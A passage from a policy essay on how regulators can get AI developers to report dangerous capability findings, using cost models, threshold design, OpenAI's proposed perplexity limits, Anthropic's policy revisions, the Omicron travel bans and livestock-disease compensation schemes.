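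| Chance of a halt | Expected cost of reporting | Does the developer report at p = 0.3? | Does it report at p = 0.6? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.3 billion | Yes | Yes |
| 25% | $0.6 billion | Yes | Yes |
| 40% | $0.9 billion | No | Yes |
| 100% | $2.1 billion | No | No |

At p = 0.3, the developer stops reporting when the chance of a halt exceeds about 31 per cent. Under stepped restrictions, the developer therefore reports moderate findings but withholds the worst ones, which the halt is meant to address.

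Developers can report most of their findings and still withhold the most dangerous ones. Suppose the industry has 100 findings. Sixty are mild, each with a 10 per cent chance of leading to a halt, 30 are moderate, each with a 25 per cent chance, and ten are severe enough to make a halt certain. A moderate finding carries three times the expected harm of a mild one, and a severe finding carries 20 times. If developers report all the mild and moderate findings but none of the severe ones, the 90 they report account for only 43 per cent of the total expected harm.

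This objection assumes that a developer knows how bad its finding is, and at first it often doesn't. A developer that can't tell which of the three groups a new result belongs to faces an average 23.5 per cent chance of a halt. The expected cost of reporting is then $0.57 billion, which is within the limit, so the developer reports everything. OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out critical ability in Astra, and confirmed that ability more than three weeks later.

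The uncertainty helps only if developers must report while they are still uncertain. A developer that can spend a month on private follow-up tests will learn which findings to hide. The reporting deadline should therefore run from the first alarming result rather than from the developer's conclusion about what it means. Deadlines for reporting deaths in drug trials already work this way.

An early report also makes later findings harder to hide. Once officials have access to the model and its test logs, their chance of noticing a hidden follow-up result might rise from 30 to 65 per cent. The reporting limit would then be $2.4 billion, enough to cover the cost of the halt. A developer that foresees this may hesitate to make the first report, but only if it already suspects that follow-up tests will lead to a halt.

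The authority can also give credit for early reporting. Suppose a developer faces a 40 per cent chance of a halt. If it reports early, the halt would be narrower and cost $1.4 billion instead of $2.0 billion, because officials would already understand the model and could let safe work continue. Reporting would then cost $0.66 billion and silence 0.3 × (1 + 0.9) + 0.2, or $0.77 billion, so the developer reports. But if a halt is certain, reporting costs $1.5 billion and silence only $1.13 billion, so the developer stays silent. Credit of this size is therefore enough to get findings in the middle of the range reported, but not the worst ones. Payment could make up the remaining difference.

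Stronger detection helps more with the strictest restrictions. For a developer to report a finding that will certainly cost it $2.1 billion, the chance of detection has to reach about 61 per cent. An authority probably can't achieve that for every test result at every company, but it could concentrate outside testers, log inspections and rewards for whistleblowers on the few developers with the most capable models, since the worst findings are likely to come from them.

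A very dangerous model also threatens its own developer. The calculations so far use an expected accident loss of $0.2 billion for every finding. If a severe finding raised that loss to about $1.2 billion, a developer would report it even if a halt were certain to follow and p were 0.3. This incentive works for accidents that people could trace to the company, but much less well if a criminal uses the model in secret or if the damage would exceed everything the company owns.

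### Results just below a threshold

A sharp threshold gives a developer a strong reason to land just below it. Suppose a rule requires safeguards costing $0.6 billion for any model that completes at least 50 of 100 hacking tasks. A score of 50 costs the developer $0.6 billion more than a score of 49, although the two models are almost equally dangerous. If the developer can lower a score of 50 by one task for less than $0.6 billion, it saves money by doing so.

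Chance alone may be enough to produce a score below 50. A model that completes 52 tasks on average has about a 31 per cent chance of scoring that low in a single run. If the developer can run the test three times and submit the lowest score, which would still be a genuine result, the chance rises to about 67 per cent.

If thousands of companies were reporting, an authority could look for a suspicious cluster of results just under the threshold. A handful of AI developers produce too few results for that, so the rule itself has to reduce the temptation to stay under the threshold. One option is to phase the safeguards in. If their cost rises evenly from zero at 40 tasks to $0.6 billion at 60, a result two tasks lower saves the developer $60 million rather than the full $0.6 billion. Phasing works for monitoring and access limits, which an authority can adjust gradually, but less well for a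 halt.

The authority can also require developers to register every run in advance and submit all the results. It can treat a model as above the threshold unless the tests rule that out, which gives the developer a reason to test more. With 100 tasks and a threshold of 50, ruling it out might require a score below about 42. Some harmless models would then go through a review, so this approach suits the ladder's second step better than its fifth.

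A gap between the score that starts safeguards and the score that ends them also helps keep the safeguards stable. If they start at 50 tasks and end at 49, ordinary variation in the score could switch them on and off. If they end at 40 instead, the developer would have to show a real change before lifting them.

### OpenAI's proposed limits and Anthropic's reply

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a series of limits for the whole AI industry. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued on 22 November that developers should promise not to cross these limits until they can better understand and monitor their models (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). The suggested measure is perplexity, which is lower when a model is better at predicting the next piece of text. In OpenAI's published figures, GPT-3.5 scores about 0.99 and the company's latest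 models score below 0.8.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that developers show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits loosen as safety methods improve. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they didn't say where to set that limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

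The proposal has an advantage over a ladder that starts with a threshold finding. Every model has a perplexity score, so a developer could reach a limit without anyone discovering that its model is dangerous. The developer would then lose less by reporting a bad hacking result, because the main restriction would apply anyway. Rivals would face the same limit, so a cautious company would fall less far behind. OpenAI wrote that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

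Publishing the score has the drawback of showing competitors where OpenAI stands, as Pachocki acknowledged in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). An authority could mostly avoid this by collecting the scores confidentially.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) includes Anthropic's own curve for pretraining loss, which carries the same information as perplexity. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it for a limit. The first is that it doesn't capture what a model learns in reinforcement learning, after pretraining. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), the other two are that developers can shift the number through the training set-up or test format, and that a limit would push them towards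 more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

Four OpenAI models illustrate the first drawback, using figures from oaoage's account of the reply.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on a general capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

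Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* uses 19 open models released between January 2025 and July 2026 to estimate how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. Among models with equal perplexity, the capability score rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models. If the same holds for the leading closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, such a limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

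Deliberate gaming would weaken the limit further. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it assigns zero probability to text that contains a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but catching subtler ones would require reading the training code and data, and perhaps training the model further to bring out abilities the developer had hidden. Some changes would be hard to classify, such as training a model to predict several pieces of text at once.

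Larsen and colleagues also warn that developers would keep discovering better training methods that the limit stopped them from using. Once the limit loosened, or if a company broke it, capabilities could jump. The same could happen after any long halt, so an authority should let work resume in stages and test the model again at each one.

Even so, they support the proposal, because a flawed shared limit would still slow progress and developers could amend it. Kaplan's objections don't rule out using perplexity to trigger an earlier step than a halt. If crossing a perplexity limit led only to a review, a developer that disguised its score would avoid only a 30-day wait. The decision to halt would then depend on measures that track the danger more directly. Anthropic suggests tracking a model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.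 Developers could try to game those too, but a developer that distorted its perplexity score would still have to pass the other tests.

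## Keeping the response to what was promised

Even if an authority specifies exactly how it will respond to a report, developers may still not report, because that commitment binds nobody else. Once a finding is public, a judge can order a longer stop, legislators can pass a stricter law, another agency can open an investigation, investors can sell their shares, and rivals can court worried customers. A developer will consider all of these risks when deciding whether to report.

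Let X be the expected cost of others' reactions to the finding. A developer that reports pays S + X. A developer that stays silent pays p(F + S + X) + h on average, so the reporting limit applies to S + X, not S alone. With the earlier limit of $0.71 billion and a scheduled restriction costing $0.6 billion, the developer will report only if it expects X to be less than about $0.11 billion. A 3 per cent chance of a court order costing $5 billion would add $0.15 billion to X, enough to keep the developer silent.

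### South Africa's report of Omicron

Governments that find a new disease face the same problem. On 24 November 2021, South Africa told the World Health Organization (WHO) about a new coronavirus variant, soon named Omicron, which its scientists had found quickly. According to *Genetic diversity and spread dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 variants present in African populations*, the variant was first found in samples from 11 November in Botswana and 14 November in South Africa, and later searches found it in South African samples from 8 November.

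Other governments reacted quickly too. Britain was the first to ban flights from the region, according to *Omicron*, a review of the variant's discovery. The United States announced a partial ban two days after South Africa's report. By 1 December, 56 countries had restricted travel, according to Health Policy Watch's *Omicron Travel Bans Violate International Health Rules*. Some bans covered neighbouring countries where nobody had yet detected the variant.

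A snap survey of more than 600 South African tourism and hospitality businesses found over $63 million in cancelled bookings within about a week. The businesses expected to lose 78 per cent of their planned trade from December to March if the travel bans stayed. The head of Cape Town's tourism body estimated that the city alone was losing $15 million a day, so the survey probably missed a large part of the total. These figures come from the industry, and they don't isolate the effect of the bans, because some travellers would have cancelled anyway out of fear of the variant.

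The bans came too late to keep Omicron out. On 30 November the Dutch public health institute, the RIVM, announced that it had found the variant in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa reported it. *Investigation of an international water polo tournament in Czechia* traced infections among Belgian, Swiss and German players who had met in Brno on 12–14 November, and concluded that Omicron had been circulating in Europe for several weeks before South Africa identified it. Britain lifted its ban on 15 December, when Omicron was already dominant there. The EU kept its restrictions on eight southern African countries until January.

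Countries that had the variant but hadn't found it faced no ban. In the ten days before 6 December, 129 of the 241 countries and territories tracked by the main database for virus sequences had submitted no sequences. Center for Global Development's *The Updated International Health Regulations Need Better Rules for Travel Restrictions* remarks that "perhaps they are the smart ones". A developer that avoids testing likewise expects to avoid restrictions by not finding anything dangerous.

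The bans also made the variant harder to study. South African laboratories had fewer flights to bring in chemicals and equipment and to send samples abroad, according to the South China Morning Post's *Omicron puts travel bans and vaccines inequity front and centre*. An AI halt could cause a similar problem if it stopped a developer's safety staff from running the model, because they would need it to build and test the safeguards required to end the halt.

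### What Article 43 requires

Nearly every country had already accepted rules against this kind of reaction. The International Health Regulations require governments to report serious outbreaks and limit what other governments may do in response. *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* traces this bargain back to the first international sanitary conference, in 1851. Under the 1969 version of the regulations, countries frequently failed to report outbreaks and routinely imposed excessive restrictions, according to *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*. Governments revised the regulations in 2005 to try to fix both problems.

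Article 43 of that version lets a country go further than the WHO recommends, but the measures must be no more restrictive than necessary for the protection the country wants. If the measures turn away travellers or goods, or delay them by more than 24 hours, the country must explain its public health reasons to the WHO. It must do so within 48 hours of imposing the measures, unless the WHO has already recommended them. The WHO can then ask the country to reconsider.

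The WHO can't overrule or punish a country that restricts travel. It advised that blanket bans would not stop the Omicron variant, but many stayed in place for weeks. Botswana's ambassador, speaking for 47 African states, said that the countries restricting travel had not followed the process. South Africa had reported the variant as it had agreed to, but it had no way to make other countries keep their side of the agreement.

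### Whether fear of bans delays reports

Worsnop (2017), in *Provoking Barriers*, explains why governments might hide outbreaks. Other states can't credibly promise to hold back once an outbreak is public, so the government that discovers it expects reporting to bring economic harm. Worsnop's 2019 study of how promptly governments reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014 found that unwillingness to report, and not just a shortage of laboratories and staff, led to delays. But researchers can't observe unwillingness directly and have to infer it from who reports late.

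*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* examines meningitis reporting in 54 African countries from 1966 to 2002, a period when the incentives to report changed twice. After an outbreak linked to the 1987 pilgrimage to Mecca, pilgrims faced stricter vaccination requirements, and fewer countries reported meningitis. The drop was sharpest among countries that had previously reported relatively few cases. After another large outbreak in 1996, a new international scheme supplied vaccines to countries that reported outbreaks, and reporting rose among countries that had not been reporting.

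Both changes fit the theory, but each has another possible explanation. Countries may have had less to report because vaccinated pilgrims brought fewer infections home. A large outbreak also gives more countries something to report, regardless of the incentives. The rise after 1996 is still encouraging for anyone designing a reporting rule, because it suggests that governments that have learned to keep quiet can start reporting.

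The Omicron case is evidence against a simple version of the theory that restrictions deter reporting. South Africa had faced months of travel restrictions after announcing the beta variant in December 2020. In *Will whoever identifies the next COVID-19 variant be punished for it?* (Green, 2022), Richard Lessells, who helped identify Omicron, said his team expected more bans and passed on its findings anyway. He worried that researchers elsewhere would be more reluctant next time.

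An AI company may find it harder to be this candid. The scientists who found Omicron didn't own the hotels that lost business to travel bans, whereas the executives who decide whether to report a dangerous model are also responsible for its sales. The outbreak evidence may therefore understate how strongly a developer would react to the prospect of a halt.

### Restrictions that did work

A promise never to restrict travel would have been a mistake. New Zealand, Taiwan and Vietnam used early bans and long quarantines for all international travellers, along with strict control of the virus at home. By the start of June 2021, the three had together reported only 197 deaths from COVID-19. Vietnam later had a serious outbreak, but New Zealand and Taiwan kept deaths low until most people had been vaccinated.

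Those restrictions were universal and came early, whereas the American ban on travel from southern Africa exempted US citizens and took effect three days after its announcement. The Center for Global Development concludes from this comparison that countries shouldn't restrict travellers by nationality or origin unless the WHO approves. Under that rule, a government that wanted to react to Omicron would have had to close its border to everyone. That might have made it hesitate, but a full closure would have had more effect.

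An AI authority could restrict every model that might have a reported ability, instead of only the model whose developer reported it. But some harmless models would then wait for tests they turn out not to need.

### The new alert level

WHO member states amended the regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025. Before then, the WHO's only formal alarm was the "public health emergency of international concern". The amendments add a higher level, the "pandemic emergency", for a disease that is spreading across many countries or is at high risk of doing so, threatens to overwhelm health systems, risks serious social and economic disruption, and needs a faster joint response. They also ask countries to cooperate on finance and on access to vaccines and medicines, which could reward reporting much as the meningitis scheme did.

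The alert level indicates how serious the WHO thinks an outbreak is, but it does little to restrain other states, because the WHO still cannot cancel a travel ban. A new committee oversees how countries carry out the regulations, but it can only advise. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025. A government that finds a new variant would therefore still depend on other states' goodwill, which South Africa did not receive, and it might fear that a higher alert level will bring more bans.

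More precise thresholds have the same weakness in AI. Even if an authority carefully defines five classes of finding, a judge or legislator can still treat a report in the mildest class as proof that the company should stop.

### Lawsuits that use developers' own words

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law and also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices the plaintiffs call unlawful, including having AI systems improve themselves and deploying systems that can escape their developers'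 control.

Their evidence includes statements by the companies' leaders. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was a one-in-four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, warned in 2023 of "civilization destruction".

These are opinions about the future, not threshold findings, and a company could stop voicing them without hiding any test results. Florida's case against OpenAI is closer to the reporting problem. On 28 September, the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. According to *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026), his motion relies on incidents that OpenAI itself has described, including the Hugging Face breach. The motion also uses the company's public support for slowing down, stating that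 "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *“Stop calling it safe”: Florida seeks temporary injunction on OpenAI*). OpenAI replied that it wanted rules for the whole industry, not for one company.

Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October, asking a court, among other things, to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they share human values. The same month, Axios reported that the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation prompted by safety incidents. Another lawsuit, which Bot Mutiny describes second-hand, accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, so developers can apparently be sued for slowing down as well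 as for continuing.

None of this proves that reporting makes a lawsuit more likely. Outsiders exposed the Hugging Face breach and the activity on government websites, so not reporting them wouldn't have kept either out of Florida's motion. Florida's request was still pending in mid-November, and no court had ruled on the nonprofits' claims. But a developer with a dangerous test result that nobody else has seen can now see from court filings how opponents might use it.

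### Ways to limit the reaction, and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to keep the report confidential. Suppose this cuts the chance that a report leads to the $5 billion court order from 3 per cent to 0.6 per cent. Reporting then costs $0.63 billion, of which $0.6 billion is for the restriction and $0.03 billion for the outside reaction. A hidden finding that comes out still draws the full outside reaction, which costs $0.15 billion, so silence costs 0.3 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.15) + 0.2, or about $0.73 billion. The developer now reports because reporting costs less than silence.

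If a report stays confidential, customers can't take precautions, outside researchers can't check the developer's tests, and voters can't tell whether officials who did nothing had good reason. Publishing it after six months, or once safeguards are in place, would partly solve these problems, but developers would then expect some of the reaction when it is published. Reports are also hard to keep secret, because a postponed launch prompts questions and one agency's promise of confidentiality may not stop another from issuing a subpoena.

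A narrower remedy limits how people can use a report in court. American law does this for air accidents. Nobody can use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about a crash in a lawsuit for damages, although the investigators' factual findings are admissible. For AI, the law could keep the report out of court but leave the original test logs available. Victims could still prove what the company knew, though it would take more work. If the protection also covered the logs, a company could keep its worst evidence out of court by attaching it to a report, which would make it harder for injured people to win damages.

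Even the broader version would have done little against the November lawsuit, which draws on interviews and incidents that were already public. An authority also can't create this protection by itself, because an executive order or an agency's promise could not bind federal and state courts. Congress could do that by statute.

Fixed maximum durations address the separate fear that a temporary restriction will never end. The Center for Global Development wants every travel restriction to expire on a set date unless the government renews it, with a plan for replacing bans with quarantine, and then quarantine with testing. An authority can put time limits on its own orders, but only legislation could limit how long a court order based on a reported finding lasts.

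A cap reduces accountability because a restriction can lapse without any official having decided that the model is safe. A cap can also be so strict that developers don't believe it. If an authority has promised to end every halt after 60 days and learns on day 59 that the model can help someone make a pathogen, it will break its promise, and most people would want it to. Developers can foresee this, so a schedule that names such exceptions in advance is easier for them to trust, even though it seems less generous.

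Independent reviewers could stop officials from exceeding the schedule, but only if they could cancel an excessive restriction within days, a power the WHO lacks under Article 43. But voters can't remove such reviewers, and many people qualified to judge a frontier model have worked for a company that builds them. Publishing the reviewers' reasons would help the public judge their work, though it could also reveal the finding that confidentiality was meant to protect.

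The best starting point is probably a short period of confidentiality and a ban on using the report itself in court. These measures make reporting less risky for companies while leaving them liable for any harm their models cause.

### When the response is milder than promised

A schedule can also fail because the promised restriction is never imposed. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set thresholds for dangerous abilities and matched each to safeguards. Anthropic committed to pausing development and release if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026.

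The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to delay a model in two situations, both involving AI that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and it will wait until it matches them. Otherwise, most of the stricter safeguards are now recommendations for the whole industry.

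Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement. The thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was inconclusive, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards needed at higher levels. If Anthropic paused alone, it argued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

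Williams and Freund describe another reason in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it, even though it had written the policy itself.

Critics objected mainly to the broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that people had relied on the pledge, and that abandoning it makes future agreements between companies and governments harder. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said it might if competitors didn't follow. He concedes that it was easy to think the commitment was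 binding.

Several critics still thought it better to drop the pledge openly than to break it quietly before a release. Williams and Freund also became more positive, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July.

Anthropic changed the rule before it had clearly reached the point where the rule required a pause. OpenAI released Astra less than a month after a finding that was supposed to stop development, which is closer to a case of a company dropping a rule when it applies. The Anthropic case still shows how a company under competitive pressure reconsiders a severe rule as its models approach the threshold.

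Developers may be more candid under a milder rule. Anthropic now promises public risk reports every three to six months, and says it will acknowledge significant risks even if it goes ahead. Its April disclosure about Mythos is consistent with this, but one disclosure isn't enough to show that the new policy caused it.

An unreliable rule can do worse than a mild one. Suppose a halt costs a developer $2 billion and averts 95 per cent of the harm where it applies. As before, the detection probability is 0.3 and the reporting limit is $0.71 billion. If the developer expects the authority to drop the halt sometimes, whether or not the developer reported the finding, the expected cost of the halt falls in proportion.

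| Chance that the authority drops the halt | Expected cost of the halt | Does the developer report? | Share of harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $2.0 billion | No | 29% |
| 25% | $1.5 billion | No | 21% |
| 50% | $1.0 billion | No | 14% |
| 75% | $0.5 billion | Yes | 24% |
| 100% | $0 | Yes | 0% |

When the chance of a reprieve is 50 per cent, the halt still deters the developer from reporting, and the authority enforces it in only half of the cases it discovers. The developer starts to report when the chance reaches about 64 per cent, but the halt then applies in only about a third of cases and averts at most 34 per cent of the harm. Safeguards that cost $0.6 billion and avert 60 per cent of the harm do better than every row of the table, as long as the authority always imposes them.

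Legislators can make a rule harder to abandon by requiring that each finding be governed by the version in force that day. Any weaker version should cover only models whose training starts after it is published. California's law doesn't limit framework rewrites in this way. Delaying weaker versions would sometimes bind a company to a badly drafted rule for one generation of models, so the law would need an exception for changes that an independent reviewer approves. The delay would also push legislators and companies to decide, while drafting, whether they would enforce a halt against a leading developer whose rivals continue.

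## Compensating developers who are halted

Under an escalation ladder, a developer may report its moderate findings but hide the worst ones because they lead to a halt. Paying developers that report could encourage them to disclose the worst findings too. Governments already compensate farmers for livestock disease, where a farmer's report can lead to the slaughter of the whole herd. In Britain's 2001 foot-and-mouth outbreak, farmers received over £1.1 billion for slaughtered animals, out of a public cost of more than £3 billion, according to official figures cited in *Compensation Payments and Animal Disease* (Fraser, 2016).

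Compensation can cause moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when someone else will bear part of the loss. A farmer who expects full payment for a sick herd has less reason to keep disease out. Likewise, an AI developer that expects full payment for a halt has less reason to avoid building a model that would need to be halted.

### Care before an outbreak and honesty after it

A livestock farmer makes two choices that officials can't see. Before an outbreak, the farmer decides how much to spend on precautions, such as disinfecting equipment and keeping wild birds away from feed. If the animals fall ill, the farmer decides whether to report the illness or quietly sell them. *Livestock Disease Indemnity Design When Moral Hazard is Followed by Adverse Selection* (Gramig, Horan and Wolf, 2008) models both choices together.

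In the model, precautions make an outbreak less likely, and smaller if it happens. A farmer who reports loses the infected animals and some business, and receives a payment. A farmer who stays silent sells the animals for whatever buyers will pay, but if government inspectors find the infection, the farmer receives the same payment minus a fine.

Compensating farmers fully for an outbreak removes their reason to prevent one. Suppose a healthy farm earns 100 and precautions cost 10. A farmer who takes precautions and has healthy animals keeps 90. If the government covers every loss from an outbreak, a farmer who skips precautions keeps 100 even if the animals get infected. But if the government cuts the payment to encourage care, farmers have more reason to sell sick animals secretly instead of reporting them.

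Gramig and colleagues therefore use two instruments, a fine and a payment. The government sets the fine high enough that even the farmer with the most to gain from silence will report. The payment can then be used to encourage precautions. It covers only part of the loss, and over at least some range it falls as the share of infected animals rises, because a badly infected herd suggests that the farmer took few precautions.

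That inference fails for the most contagious diseases, which can spread widely even on a well-run farm. For those, Gramig and colleagues suggest not cutting the payment when infection is widespread. They also describe a rule in Belgium and the Netherlands under which farmers receive nothing for animals that have already died and only part of the value of sick ones. Farmers lose money each day they wait to report, so the rule encourages early reports without an explicit fine.

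Most governments use a single payment for both purposes, and Fraser asks whether that can ever work. In the main example, a healthy herd is worth 100 and a sick one fetches 50 in a quick sale. A farmer who hides an outbreak has a 10 per cent chance of being caught and, if caught, pays a fine equal to the compensation. Precautions cost 10 and raise the chance of a healthy year from 55 to 75 per cent.

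A farmer with a sick herd gets a payment of D by reporting it and an average of 50 − 0.1D by hiding it, so reporting is more profitable when D is above about 45.5. Precautions raise the chance of a healthy year by 20 points, and an outbreak costs the farmer 100 − D, so precautions are worthwhile when 0.2 × (100 − D) is at least 10, which means D can be at most 50. Fraser's farmers also dislike risk, which widens the range slightly, to between 45.2 and 50.5 per cent of the herd's market value.

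This range is narrow, and it disappears if precautions cost 12 instead of 10, because no payment then produces both care and honesty. If they cost 8, any payment from 45.2 to 60.3 does. Raising the chance of being caught from 10 to 15 per cent lowers the bottom of the range to 43.1. British law requires payment at full market value, which is far above the range in all of Fraser's examples. Fraser concludes that this almost certainly destroys farmers' incentive to pay for precautions voluntarily.

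Fraser's numbers are illustrative, and a government can't know what precautions cost on each farm, so the result supports using separate instruments more than searching for one perfect payment. Where disease is common, Fraser also recommends subsidising precautions.

### What payments have changed in practice

The best evidence that payment affects reporting comes from scrapie, a fatal brain disease of sheep. From 1952 the US government paid farmers for infected animals, and it changed the rate several times. It first paid $75 for a registered sheep, and from 1979 it paid two-thirds of the appraised value, up to $300. *Animal disease incidence and indemnity eradication programs* (Kuchler and Hamm, 2000) found that farmers offered more infected sheep when the government paid more.

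In 1993 the government announced one last payment before the scheme ended. Confirmed scrapie cases rose to more than double the number in the year before or the year after. Scrapie takes months or years to develop, so the disease itself is unlikely to have surged and receded so fast. Farmers were probably looking harder, or reporting animals they would otherwise have kept quiet about. They may also have reported some of the extra cases earlier than they otherwise would have.

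Surveys support the same conclusion, although people's stated reasons are weaker evidence than their behaviour. In *Norwegian farmers' vigilance in reporting sheep showing scrapie-associated signs*, 87 per cent of farmers rated state compensation for the cost of control measures as important or very important.

A promise of compensation does less to encourage reporting if developers doubt they will be paid. *An Assessment of the Economic Impacts of the 2019 African Swine Fever Outbreaks in Vietnam* describes a compensation scheme with changing rules, heavy paperwork and long delays. An AI developer that sees only a 50 per cent chance of being paid will value a promise of $1 billion at $500 million. Monthly payments during the halt would be easier to trust than a settlement afterwards.

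Compensation may also fail to cover the loss that worries people most. Delabouglise, Antoine‐Moussiaux and colleagues (2015), in *The Perceived Value of Passive Animal Health Surveillance*, interviewed Vietnamese poultry farmers about bird flu. The farmers expected news of an outbreak to lower market prices, a loss that payment for slaughtered birds doesn't cover. They could also treat, destroy or sell the birds instead of reporting. For an AI developer, the lawsuits and lost customers that may follow a report are the equivalent of the price drop.

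Evidence that payment reduces care is harder to find. Muhammad and Jones (2008), in *The impact of federal indemnification on livestock biosecurity*, point out that every American livestock producer qualifies for federal payment, so researchers have no uninsured group for comparison. In their theoretical model, payment reduces care less when precautions work well and when the producer still bears some of the loss.

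American bird-flu policy offers some indirect evidence. In the outbreak that began in December 2014, the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the US Department of Agriculture, at first compensated farms in full whether or not they had a plan for keeping disease out. In 2016 it began requiring farms to state that they had such a plan and were following it. In 2018 it added an audit of the paperwork every two years.

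Checking farms' documents didn't prevent repeated infections. APHIS's *Payment of Indemnity and Compensation for Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza* (2024) reports that 67 commercial sites were infected with bird flu at least twice in the outbreak that began in 2022, and 19 of them at least three times. The agency paid about $227 million for animals at these sites, roughly 18 per cent of its $1.25 billion in compensation. It concluded that inspectors had to look at the farms as well as the documents, and gave moral hazard as a reason for changing the rules.

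These figures don't prove that expecting payment made the farmers careless. Wild birds were the main source of infection, and some farms lie near wetlands or other infected farms. APHIS also found that no previously infected site that restocked after a voluntary audit was reinfected within 180 days of restocking, but farmers who volunteer for audits may be more careful than others.

The rules in force in June 2026 make payment depend on precautions. Under *Claims not allowed* in the Code of Federal Regulations, a large poultry farm gets nothing for birds lost to bird flu unless it had an approved plan and was following it. A farm that has already had an infection must pass an audit before it restocks, and then another every six months until its state is free of the disease. The government also refuses to pay anyone who broke quarantine. It doesn't pay for birds that a farmer moved into an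 infected zone if they fall ill before the zone has been clear for 14 days. Small farms are exempt from the plan and the audits, but farms above the size limits raise more than 97 per cent of turkeys and 99 per cent of broiler chickens.

### How much a halted developer must receive

Let K be a payment that goes only to developers that report. A developer that reports then loses S − K, where S is the cost of the restriction. Silence still costs p(F + S) + h on average, as in the reporting limit, so the developer will report if

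K ≥ S(1 − p) − pF − h

Reporting the earlier severe finding costs the developer $2.1 billion. With the same $1 billion concealment penalty and $0.2 billion accident loss, the smallest payment that would get the developer to report is $0.97 billion if the probability of detection is 0.3, and $0.04 billion if it is 0.6.

Better detection can therefore replace almost all of the payment. Each ten-percentage-point increase in the probability of detection reduces the payment by $0.31 billion. If outside testers and log inspections cost $200 million a year and raise that probability from 0.3 to 0.6, they pay for themselves as long as a halt occurs at least once every four and a half years. They also expose findings that developers would hide no matter how large the payment was.

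As in the livestock model, a larger penalty could replace the payment, but at p = 0.3 the penalty would have to be about $4.2 billion. Payment is most useful where detection is poor and the developer's wealth limits the fine.

The payment also has an upper limit, because it must leave the developer a reason to take care. Suppose a precaution, such as removing dangerous material from the training data, costs $50 million and lowers the chance of a severe finding from 20 to 10 per cent. The developer will take this precaution only if a halt would still cost it at least $500 million after compensation, so the payment can't exceed $1.6 billion.

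| Detection probability | Smallest payment that secures a report | Largest payment that preserves the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $1.59 billion | $1.60 billion |
| 0.3 | $0.97 billion | $1.60 billion |
| 0.6 | $0.04 billion | $1.60 billion |

At p = 0.1 the two limits almost meet, and if the precaution were slightly more expensive, no payment would work. As in Fraser's model, better detection gives the authority a larger margin for error. The authority will make mistakes because developers know more than it does about what a halt costs.

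Payment is a poor way to get developers to test. If a test has the same cost and probabilities as in the earlier example, a developer would run it only if promised $1.79 billion, which is more than the precaution allows. As before, a fine for skipping the test works better. If the authority detects half of the skipped tests, a fine of about $165 million makes the $0.97 billion payment enough to get developers to test as well.

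An AI authority therefore has three hidden choices to influence, where the livestock model has two.

| Developer's choice | Main instrument | Role of the payment |
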